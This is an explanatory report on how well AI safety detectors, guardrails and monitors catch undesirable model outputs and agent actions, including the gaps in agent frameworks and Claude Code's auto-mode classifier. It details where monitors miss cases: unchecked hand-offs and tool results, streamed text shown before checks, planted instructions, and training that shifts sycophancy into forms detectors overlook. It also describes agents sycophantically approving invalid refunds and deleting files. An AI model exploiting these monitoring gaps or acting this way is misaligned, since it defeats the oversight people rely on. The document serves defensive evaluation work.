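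| Detector | F1, older benchmarks | F1, new requests | Recall, new requests | Recall, new replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PolyGuard-Qwen** | 0.77 | 0.34 | 21% | 24% |
| **Nemotron-8B** | 0.76 | 0.25 | 14% | 9% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-20B** | 0.71 | 0.84 | 72% | 44% |
| **Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B** | 0.69 | 0.08 | 4% | 3% |
| **Llama-Guard-3-8B** | 0.60 | 0.06 | 3% | 5% |

Only gpt-oss-safeguard maintained its performance on the new requests. It was also the only one of the five classifiers to receive the relevant rule with each input; the others relied on the categories they had learned. But even with the rule, it missed more than half of the violating replies, and a behaviour detector has to judge replies.

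The benchmark changes the rules, the languages and the difficulty together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Zhao and colleagues also built it alongside their own detector, BabelGuard. BabelGuard's larger version had a recall of 97% on the new requests, but it was trained on requests produced by the same process, so that figure doesn't show how it would handle unfamiliar rules. Its recall was 49% on replies, which were not in its training data.

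### Other languages

A detector trained mostly on English has seen few examples of harm in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports much higher miss rates on translated harmful prompts than on English ones. An early version of the detector also flagged harmless text, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Its training data included translations of only the harmful examples, so it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. Including harmful and acceptable examples in every language corrected this.

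Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems that moderate people's messages. Their test cases contrast harmful messages with harmless ones that look similar, such as an insult and a friendly remark containing the same swear word. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two less accurately than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. An upgrade can therefore raise average performance while barely helping speakers of those two languages.

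Reporting only false alarms can hide low recall. A classifier that detects little harm in a language may also flag few acceptable messages, so the language it handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated, as Sabadin and colleagues found.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English, though results varied by type of harm. This finding is based on human labels. The exercise also used an LLM judge, and the organisers concluded that people still need to check its verdicts on subtle harms.

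### New versions of the watched model

Developers often keep a detector when they replace the model it monitors. They can't simply reuse an activation probe, because the new model computes different activations and the probe's weights no longer pick out the same information. A text detector will still run, but it may miss the behaviour if the new model expresses it in a different style.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested how changes of style affect deception probes within one family of models. The probes had areas under the ROC curve above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but became unreliable when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data. This suggests that developers can prevent some of the decline by collecting more varied examples, although Kumar did not test whether a detector built for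 one model version works on the next.

Detectors that read a model's written reasoning also depend on how well that reasoning reflects what the model does. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) examines 508 cases where the reasoning looked safe but the reply was harmful. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an activation probe caught 38.4% of them. A classifier that tracked the probe's scores over time caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable, so recall measured on earlier models' reasoning may not apply to it.

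### Selection against a detector

Training against a detector can change how a model expresses a behaviour. Suppose a model gives 100 sycophantic answers per 1,000, of which 60 are open flattery and 40 are implied deference. The detector from the start of this section catches 54 of the openly flattering answers and 6 of the implicitly deferential ones. We also assume that training removes exactly the sycophancy the detector catches and that the detector has no false alarms.

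| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 60 | 6 |
| Implied deference | 40 | 34 |
| Sycophantic in total | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged | 60 | 10.5 |
| Recall | 60% | 26% |

The model's sycophancy has fallen by 60%, but flags have fallen by 83%, so the drop in flags overstates the improvement. Most of the remaining sycophancy is of a kind the detector rarely catches, so the detector's recall has dropped from 60% to 26% even though the detector has not changed.

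Making a model retry when the detector flags its answer has a similar effect within a single conversation. If the system delivers only answers that the detector has passed, the detector has missed every undesirable answer that reaches a user. Running the same detector over the delivered answers would find almost none of the undesirable ones.

Filtering training data does not reliably prevent sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophantic models. One possible reason is that the filters missed some sycophantic examples, which stayed in the data. To measure how much sycophancy remains after filtering or training, a developer needs human labels, or at least a second detector that was not used in either step. If the second detector misses the same kinds of examples as the first, the developer will still underestimate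 how much remains.

### Long conversations

Some behaviour is visible only over several messages. *FIGS* includes a rule that a model should not abandon a well-supported position just because the user insists. In one example, the user is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model first says that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent, but calls the delay deliberate when the user asks it to take their side. The same reply would be reasonable if the user had just produced the colleague's admission. A detector that reads only the last reply can't tell these cases apart.

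Research on scam messages gives an idea of how many cases a detector could miss by checking messages one at a time. The system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) correctly identified 126 scam conversations. It detected 94 of them by reading the conversation as a whole, and only 32 through checks on single messages.

Giving the detector the whole conversation can also lower recall if the detector averages over all tokens, as the linear probe described earlier does. If 50 tokens of flattery raise the average by 1 in a conversation of 500 tokens, they raise it by only 0.1 in a conversation of 5,000, which may not be enough to cross the threshold.

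Checking each reply separately avoids this dilution but gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 2% per reply would produce at least one false alarm in 45% of acceptable conversations with 30 replies. However, the errors probably aren't independent. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), after the detector flagged a risk such as encouraging emotional attachment, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same risk in the next reply. These figures are based on detections, so they may reflect repeated false alarms as well as persistent behaviour.

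Developers also tend to test classifiers on conversations simpler than real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a detector for conversations in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules. Its ROC area was 0.98 when the harmless test conversations were synthetic, but 0.76 when they were real. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real harmless ones. A developer would have to raise the threshold a lot to make the detector usable, which would lower recall.

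### The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, published a test of ChatGPT's parental alerts, which may also depend on long histories. If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, ChatGPT can alert them when the teenager's messages suggest a serious risk, such as suicide or self-harm. This system detects a user's distress, not a model's behaviour, but it also has to decide how much to infer from a single conversation. OpenAI employees review all flagged content first and aim to notify parents within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

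For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and posed as teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. In a wider set of tests, they received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about these subjects. Two were for an account that had sent 990 prompts, and they arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two were for an account with 450 prompts and arrived within an hour.

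Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes, but other explanations also fit. OpenAI says that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had not reached that point. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company argued that the tests may therefore not show whether alerts "work as designed". Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while the new ones were free, and the hundreds of prompts in the paid accounts gave the system many more chances to send an alert.

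The test shows that the system can miss explicit disclosures, but it doesn't measure recall. Psychiatrists judged that 792 of the prompts on the two older accounts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. Dividing the 4 alerts by 792 would not give recall, because one alert can cover a whole conversation and a prompt that warrants a hotline number doesn't necessarily warrant an alert. Even if twelve of the new accounts had been properly linked and independent of one another, getting no alerts from them would be compatible with an alert rate of up to 22%. When an alert is missing, outsiders also can't tell whether the detector failed to flag the conversation, an employee dismissed the flag, or the message failed to arrive.

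### Repairing a classifier after a change

Sandoval and Topcu's August 2026 study also tested a way to add a developer's own rules to an existing classifier without retraining it. The classifier first labels an item safe or unsafe. A probe then reads the classifier's internal activations and estimates the probability that the label is wrong under the developer's policy. If the probability is above one half, the system reverses the label.

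One probe is used for safe verdicts, which can be wrong only by missing a violation, and the other for unsafe verdicts, which can be wrong only by blocking something acceptable. Separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared one in all 60 of the study's comparisons. The method works because a classifier's activations contain more information than its verdict reflects, and the probes learn which parts matter from labelled examples of the new policy.

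Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method recovered between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. These percentages are shares of the misses, not recall figures. If a classifier's original recall were 60%, recovering 29% of its misses would raise recall to 72%, and recovering 81% would raise it to 92%. The gain would be smaller if the method also reversed some correct flags.

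When the missing rule was the one against agreeing to help, the method raised recall on one dataset to within 1.8 points of the level for familiar rules, but a gap remained on the other dataset. The false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8% in the case with the 81% recovery, although it fell in three of the six combinations.

GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying the written policy. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels, agreement improved in four combinations but fell in two, including from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard on the dataset it was trained on. The method also needs access to the classifier's activations. When it used only the classifier's confidence score, the share of misses recovered for Llama-Guard-3 fell from 70% to 22% on one dataset, because the classifier had confidently labelled many of the missed items safe.

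The study then simulated changes in traffic by injecting new categories of harm, one at a time. After an alarm, the system retrained the probes on up to four batches of 300 labelled items. It accepted the update if, on a separate block of 300 items, recall had fallen by no more than 5 points from its earlier level and the false alarm rate had risen by no more than 5. The system accepted an update in 79 of 100 episodes, but recall on that block improved in only 44 of the 79, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median gain was 1.4 points, or about one more unsafe item caught per block.

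A check with 300 labels is also imprecise, because recall depends only on the unsafe items among them:

standard error = √( recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of unsafe items )

In one episode, about a fifth of the items were unsafe, so a block of 300 would contain about 60 unsafe items. At a recall of 79%, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the permitted drop. Sandoval and Topcu report standard errors of 3 to 7 points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 to 14 points either way. In their tests, one repair that failed on 300 labels passed on 2,820. All this evidence comes from simulated changes and from English exchanges with a single prompt and reply, so the method's performance on real traffic is unknown.

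### Noticing a decline

A steady flag rate is poor evidence that recall has held up, because a new kind of failure that the detector misses can spread without changing the number of flags. Sandoval and Topcu's alarm instead uses the probes' estimates of how often safe verdicts are wrong. In the main test, it detected all ten new categories, typically once a category made up about 11.5% of traffic. Because the test increased each category's share gradually, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived by then. When the researchers injected several categories one after another, two of the later ones never triggered an alarm, so nobody labelled any items to find out what the classifier had missed.

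By repeatedly labelling random samples of unflagged outputs, people can find failures that no alarm was designed to detect. The labels also let a developer estimate recall on current traffic, but small samples reveal only large changes. In the earlier worked example, labellers found 20 misses among 2,000 unflagged responses. If recall fell from 62% to 52% while the number of catches stayed the same, they would expect to find 30. Even if nothing had changed, two samples would differ by ten or more misses about one time in eight, so the developer would need larger samples or several rounds to be confident that recall had fallen. More misses can also mean that the behaviour has become more common, so each round has to compare misses with catches.

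Seeded test cases are known undesirable outputs that a developer sends through the detector at regular intervals. They take little work to run once labelled. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the result suggests a change in the detector or the software around it, but they can't show whether a new model expresses the behaviour differently. To test that, the developer has to give the new model the same prompts and label its answers.

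Common Sense Media ran the same test on ChatGPT's own replies before and after the launch of the teen version. The share of replies that gave a hotline number when one was warranted fell from 33% to 23%, Engadget reports. The test could not identify the cause, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model as well as the teen settings between the two rounds.

User reports can reveal kinds of failure that no test set contains, as they did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A single confirmed report of an unflagged failure shows that the detector missed a case. But the number of reports depends on how many people use the product and what they complain about, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that a sycophancy detector is still working.

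## What guardrails check in pipelines and agent frameworks

A detector can miss an undesirable output by misclassifying it or by never receiving it. The second problem is common with agents, which retrieve documents, run tools and pass work to one another before the user sees an answer.

### One request through an agent pipeline

A shop might handle refunds with two AI agents. A customer asks for a refund on a coffee machine delivered 45 days ago and insists that the 30-day return period hasn't ended. The support agent gives in and passes the case to a payments agent, which pays the refund. A detector could run at any of these steps.

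| Step | What happens | What a detector sees there |
|---|---|---|
| **User message** | "I'm well within the 30 days, so please refund me." | The customer's claim, before either agent has done anything |
| **Retrieved text** | The return policy and the delivery date | The facts that contradict the claim |
| **Model output** | "You're right, you can still return it." | A reasonable answer, unless the detector also has the delivery date |
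| **Tool call** | The support agent marks the order as eligible | A valid command with a valid order number |
| **Tool result** | "Return approved" | A confirmation |
| **Hand-off** | "Eligible return. Please refund £180." | A routine instruction to the payments agent |
| **Final answer** | "Your £180 refund is on its way." | A polite and accurate sentence |

The sycophancy is easiest to catch in the model output, but the detector also needs the retrieved text. A detector that reads only the final answer to the customer would miss it, because the refund really is on its way by then and the answer shows no sign of sycophancy.

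### Coverage and end-to-end recall

Coverage is the share of undesirable cases that the system shows to the detector. End-to-end recall is the share of all undesirable cases that the system flags, and it is the product of two ratios:

end-to-end recall = flagged ÷ all undesirable cases

= (shown ÷ all undesirable cases) × (flagged ÷ shown)

= coverage × recall on the cases shown

Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 undesirable actions, of which the detector receives 600 and flags 480. Its coverage is 60% and its recall on the actions it receives is 80%, so end-to-end recall is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%. Of the 520 unflagged actions, the detector received 120 but failed to flag them, and it never received the other 400.

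Even a perfect detector would flag only 600 of the 1,000 actions, because the other 400 never reach it. Raising the detector's recall from 80% to 95% would catch 90 more. Adding a second detector that receives 300 of the 400 unseen actions would instead catch 150 more, even at 50% recall, and raise end-to-end recall to 63%.

The share of traffic a detector reads is a poor estimate of its coverage. A detector might read 95% of all messages but cover only 60% of undesirable actions, if the rest are in the other 5% of messages. Estimating coverage therefore requires sampling from every step of the pipeline. A developer who samples only the cases the detector passed will find the 120 undesirable actions it misclassified, but none of the 400 it never received.

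Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a gap of this kind in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the default settings, Codex's automatic reviewer checks only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace. An agent that deletes the wrong files inside the workspace would not trigger a review, however good the reviewer is.

### What three frameworks check by default

The OpenAI Agents SDK, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and LangChain are software kits for building agents or adding checks to them. In all three, a developer has to add the guardrails, and the framework's defaults then determine which steps the guardrails check. The table shows those defaults in the official documentation as of the dates given. For NeMo, it covers the version that plugs into LangChain agents, and for LangChain, the built-in check for personal data such as email addresses and card numbers.

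| | OpenAI Agents SDK | NeMo Guardrails | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation dated** | 19 March and 25 November 2026 | 24 October 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| **User message** | First agent only | Yes | Yes |
| **Model text between tool calls** | No | Yes | Off by default |
| **Tool-call arguments** | Only for functions with their own guardrail | No | Off by default |
| **Tool results** | Only for functions with their own guardrail | No | Off by default |
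| **Final answer** | Last agent only | Yes | Off by default |
| **Timing of the input check** | Alongside the model | Before each model call | Before the model call |

By default, OpenAI's guardrails do not check the middle of a chain of agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. In the refund example, the input guardrail would check the customer's message and the output guardrail would check the closing sentence, but neither would check the support agent's answer or the hand-off. The guide warns about this gap and recommends putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect. A guardrail on the refund function would run on every refund, whichever agent called the function.

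That advice does not work for every tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the JavaScript version, excludes tools that OpenAI hosts and the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. A coding agent can do a lot of damage with these tools. Developers can instead require approval for such actions, which pauses the run even when the request comes from an agent further down the chain.

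NeMo's checks run at more steps but cover less of the content at each one. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes checks that run before and after every model call, including the calls between tool uses. However, they cover only the text of a message and miss the arguments of a tool call, which are in a separate field. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the guardrail misses a social security number that an agent sends by email. Tool results also skip the input check, so instructions planted on a web page could reach the model.

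NeMo's output checks can raise false alarms when an agent calls a tool, because the text of the agent's message is often empty and some LLM judges flag empty text as a violation. NVIDIA suggests turning off the output checks as a workaround, but warns that this also removes the last check on anything that came in through a tool.

LangChain lets developers attach checks before or after the whole run and around each model or tool call. According to LangChain's *Guardrails*, the personal-data check covers only user messages unless the developer turns on the settings for outputs and tool results. The guide doesn't cover calls between agents, but developers attach checks to each agent separately, so a second agent presumably needs its own.

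### Checks that run too late to hold anything back

OpenAI's input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail flags the input. For example, if the check takes three seconds and the agent issues a refund in one, the refund goes through before the check finishes. A developer can change one setting to make the agent wait for the check.

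Streaming causes the same problem with text. OpenAI's output guardrails run on the finished output, so an application that displays an answer while the model is still writing it, as most chatbots do, has already shown it to the user before the guardrails run.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes how NeMo can check a streamed answer in chunks of 200 tokens, adding the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk for context. By default, NeMo sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check finds a violation, the stream stops with an error message, but the user has already received the offending chunk. Developers can set stream_first to False to hold each chunk back until it passes, but this delays every chunk.

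When a developer turns on output checking, LangChain's personal-data check holds back the last 128 characters of a stream until more text arrives, so that it can recognise a card number split across two pieces. The start of any match longer than 128 characters can still get through. A short hold-back works for patterns with a known length, but it can't contain a sycophantic argument that runs over several paragraphs.

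### Sycophancy between turns and between agents

A guardrail can check every answer and still lack the context needed to recognise sycophancy. The documentation for each of the three frameworks includes a sample output check in which a language model judges an answer without seeing the user's message. NVIDIA's sample checks for explicit, abusive or harmful content, and the answer alone may be enough for that. If a developer replaced that policy with "must not be sycophantic", the judge would have to assess "You're right, you can still return it" without knowing what the customer had claimed or when the machine arrived. The samples are only starting points, and a developer can pass the judge more context.

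Checking one message at a time can also miss sycophancy that builds over several turns, as when a model gives way to a user who keeps insisting. LangChain's sample keyword filter checks even less, since it reads only the first message in the stored conversation.

A hand-off between agents makes detection even harder. The payments agent receives "Eligible return" as a settled fact, with no record that the customer insisted or that the support agent changed its mind. If it then pays the refund, it is following its instructions correctly, and a detector monitoring it has nothing to flag. Copying the whole conversation into the hand-off would preserve the evidence, but the payments agent might then also defer to the customer.

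No published study appears to measure how much sycophancy guardrails catch in such pipelines, or how often one agent's undue agreement becomes another's premise. The three frameworks' guides give no recall figures for sycophancy. Developers could test their own systems by running the same case with and without the customer's false claim and comparing the hand-offs. Any difference would come from the claim or from randomness in the models, which repeated runs would reveal.

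In the refund example, the refund function could also look up the delivery date and block refunds more than 30 days after it. This check does not require judging sycophancy, but it works only where there is a definite rule and a reliable record to check against. There is no such rule or record when a user asks whether to leave their partner.

### Judging whether an action is authorised

Two studies from October 2026 measured how well guardrails judge agents' actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guardrails respond to whether an action is authorised or only to whether it looks risky. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The operation is allowed in two of them and forbidden in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn permission. A guardrail that always blocks refunds, or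 always allows them, therefore gets half of the contexts wrong. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 contexts and were unanimous on 186.

The main test used 40 scenarios, with 80 allowed and 80 forbidden requests in total. If the guardrail approved a request, the operation ran in a test environment. Any other reply, including one the software couldn't read, blocked the operation. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

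| Guardrail | Forbidden requests stopped (recall) | Allowed requests stopped (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 100% | 0% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | 100% | 0% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 92.5% | 18.8% |
| **NeMo self-check, using Qwen3.5-9B** | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| **Granite Guardian** | 78.8% | 13.8% |
| **PolicyGuard** | 41.3% | 42.5% |
| **Nemotron** | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 10.0% | 0% |

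Two guardrails made no mistakes, but the test included only 80 forbidden requests, so their true miss rate could still be almost 4%. PolicyGuard blocked allowed requests about as often as forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard did badly because it checks for harmful content, and an unauthorised refund contains none.

A guardrail that often fails to return a usable verdict can also appear to have perfect recall if the system blocks requests whenever the check fails. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list its findings and evidence along with its verdict, and the system blocked all 80 forbidden requests. The model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because the model's replies were unusable, mostly due to formatting errors. It also blocked 70 of the 80 allowed requests. If the system had let requests through when the check failed, recall would have been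 22 ÷ 80 = 28%. When the researchers forced the model to write in a valid format, the guardrail still blocked every forbidden request and let 71 allowed ones through.

Compared with asking only for a verdict, the new format let through 13 more of the allowed requests but blocked two that had passed before, a change that the totals alone would not show. One of the two was a $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100.

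The results for NeMo's self-check show that recall is hard to predict from a framework's name alone. Using Qwen3.5-9B, it let through 14 of the 80 forbidden requests with its original prompt and 43 with the prompt used to compare methods. In three further runs with more random sampling, it let through 74, 60 and 80. Its recall therefore ranged from 0% to 82.5% with the same underlying model.

Jing and colleagues also tested adding a second guardrail, using 1,215 requests under formal access rules, 448 of them forbidden. Qwen3.5-27B alone approved one forbidden request and wrongly stopped 10 of the 767 allowed ones. When gpt-oss-safeguard also had to approve each request, the forbidden request was stopped, but the number of allowed requests stopped rose from 10 to 181. Adding the weaker Qwen3.5-9B instead failed to stop the forbidden request and stopped another 109 allowed ones.

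In all these tests, the guardrail received the policy and the relevant evidence and made a single decision. In a real pipeline, something has to collect that evidence first. In the refund example, a guardrail that received only the hand-off could not check the support agent's claim that the return was eligible.

### Judging what a command will do

A guardrail that reads only the text of a shell command may be unable to tell whether the command is harmful, because its effect can depend on other files. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command removes. In one workspace it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

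Their system, Caper, runs the command before judging it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment without network access.
2. It runs the command there, records what happens, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected files such as passwords.
4. An LLM judge compares the report with the user's request.
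5. If the judge approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

One of the two benchmarks consists of 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool with a harmless name also deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 1.0% of the twins. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without any approval, 7.8% with Caper, and between 35.3% and 94.1% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode.

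gpt-oss-safeguard, which made no mistakes in Jing and colleagues' main test, blocked the harmful command in 14.7% of the dangerous tasks here and the harmless one in 15.7% of the twins. That is no better than guessing. The prompts and tasks differ between the studies, but the most likely explanation is that in the first the deciding evidence was in the text, and in the second it was in a file the guardrail didn't receive.

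A stricter judge would not have solved this. Caper's own judge, given the full dialogue but no report of effects, reduced harm to 17.6% and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the command's effects from the files it could read, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge blocked just as many twins. The judge could pass the harmless commands only when it had a report of their actual effects.

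On the other benchmark, 682 development tasks with risks such as leaked passwords, the advantage was smaller. Harm was 19.7% without approval, 6.7% with Caper, and between 14.8% and 21.2% with the existing systems. Caper's median approval time was 3.2 seconds, and its total cost was about 2 cents per task.

Caper covers only shell commands, so it misses harmful edits made through other tools. The container has no network access because restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already been sent out. A tool could also run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later, which neither benchmark tests.

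### What happens after a flag

A detector's result has no effect until other software or a person acts on it. Some of the usual responses stop the flagged output or action, and others let it go ahead.

| Response | What happens | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | The system stops the output or action | The refund function doesn't run |
| **Rewrite** | The system changes it before passing it on | The customer reads the correct deadline |
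| **Retry** | The agent receives the reason and tries again | The support agent checks the delivery date |
| **Warn** | It goes ahead with a notice | The customer reads that staff may reverse the refund |
| **Escalate** | It waits for a person | An employee approves or rejects the refund |
| **Log** | It goes ahead and the system keeps a record | An auditor finds the refund a week later |

The frameworks support several responses to a flag. In OpenAI's SDK, a flag can end the whole run, or a tool guardrail can reject one call with a message and let the agent continue. NeMo can replace a flagged answer with a standard notice, and LangChain can redact personal data or stop with an error. Explaining a block to the agent can let it finish the task. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a database migration command would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked it, the agent backed up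 the database and ran only the migration part.

A block or a rewrite helps only if it comes before the effect, so the share of undesirable actions that a system prevents has a third factor:

share prevented = coverage × recall × share of correct flags that arrive in time

If a quarter of the 480 correct flags in the earlier example came too late, the system would prevent 360 of the 1,000 actions, or 36%. StepShield's early intervention rate measures something close to the third factor, since it counts flags that come within a few steps of an agent's first violation.

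Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, one of the six existing systems, which gives the agent a summary of its changes only after a command has run and then lets it undo them. In the tasks with hidden damage, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. YoloFS normally has a person review the changes before they become final. The test left out that step, so some of the damage might not have lasted, though a review at that point can't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent.

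OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, so an action early in a session can go unreviewed for much longer than 30 minutes. If an agent deletes a folder in the first minute of a two-hour session, almost two and a half hours could pass before the monitor flags it. Staff can still restore the folder if there is a backup. If the agent exposed a password instead, staff can cancel it, but someone may have used it in the meantime.

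## Two-stage checks and human approval: the case of Claude Code

Developers often add a second check after a detector, either another detector or a person. The second check lowers both recall and the false alarm rate if the system stops an action only when both checks flag it, and raises both rates if a flag from either check is enough.

The table shows this for two hypothetical detectors with independent errors, each with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

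| Rule | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| **One detector alone** | 80% | 5% |
| **Both must flag** | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| **Either may flag** | 1 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 96% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% |

Multiplying the two miss rates, as in the last row, is valid only if the misses are independent. In general,

share missed by both = first detector's miss rate × second detector's miss rate on the cases the first one missed

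### Misses that overlap

Detectors tend to miss the same cases because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the undesirable actions are easy to detect and both detectors catch all of them, while each detector misses 40% of the difficult half. Each then has an overall miss rate of 20%. Even if their errors within the difficult half are independent, 16% of that half (0.40 × 0.40) gets past both. That is 8% of all undesirable actions, twice the 4% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give.

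A judge's recall can also depend on the quality of the model it checks. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested chatbots that answer patients' questions before a colonoscopy. An LLM judge checked each answer, and a filter replaced those the judge marked incorrect with advice to contact a healthcare provider. The last column shows the judge's recall on each model's errors, calculated from the published counts.

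| Model | Errors before the filter | Errors after | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Large** | 80 of 251 answers (31.9%) | 27 (10.8%) | 66% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 52 of 237 (21.9%) | 29 (12.2%) | 44% |
| **o3** | 15 of 231 (6.5%) | 12 (5.2%) | 20% |

The estimate of the judge's recall on o3 is based on only 15 errors, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%, but the pattern is plausible. A stronger model avoids the mistakes that are easy to spot, and a judge is more likely to miss the ones it still makes. A developer who measured the judge on Mistral Large's answers and multiplied the miss rates would expect errors in 6.5% × 34% = 2.2% of o3's answers after filtering, less than half the actual figure. The researchers concluded that the filter was impractical as a safety mechanism because it left too many harmful errors.

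### Cheap filters in front of expensive judges

Many systems save money by running a cheap filter on everything and an expensive judge only on what the filter flags. Overall recall can't exceed the filter's recall, because the judge never receives the cases the filter misses.

*SkillGate* (2026) describes a system of this kind for finding malicious skill files, which give coding agents instructions for particular tasks. A pattern filter searches every file, and the 67% of files without a match skip the judge. If we assume that a tenth of all malicious files are among them, recall is at most 90%, even with a perfect judge.

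The filter also limits what the judge sees within a file. By default, the judge receives 500 characters on each side of a match, from at most 20 places in the file and up to 8,000 characters in total. This directs the judge to the suspicious passages and saves tokens, and *SkillGate* found that allowing 20 excerpts worked better than a tighter limit. But if the filter flags a file for one passage, the judge could miss a malicious instruction elsewhere in the file that matches no pattern. A full excerpt is at least 1,000 characters long, so many harmless matches could also fill the 8,000 characters before the judge reaches the harmful part.

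The first stage of a two-stage check therefore needs very high recall, but it can raise many false alarms if the second stage removes them. Anthropic designed the guardrail in its coding agent, Claude Code, this way.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Some turned the requests off altogether. Auto mode, which Anthropic first released as a research preview, uses automatic checks to decide instead. It divides actions into three tiers:

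- Tier 1 contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. They run without a check.
- Tier 2 contains file edits inside the project folder. They also run without a check, because checking them would slow down routine coding and the user can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code.
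- Tier 3 contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, and file operations outside the project. These go to a classifier.

Some users had set rules that allowed any shell command or any Python script. Auto mode suspends such rules, since they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier is an LLM judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. In the first stage it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in a second stage, where it reasons before answering. The system blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

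At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see tool results, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

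The classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs because its input leaves out tool results. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. A command's effects can also depend on files already in the project, as in Wu and colleagues' tests with hidden damage, and the input doesn't include what the agent read in those files.

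A separate probe screens tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Because the probe and the classifier read different material, text that gets past the probe can't directly mislead the classifier. This should make their misses less correlated, though Anthropic gives no figures for how often both miss.

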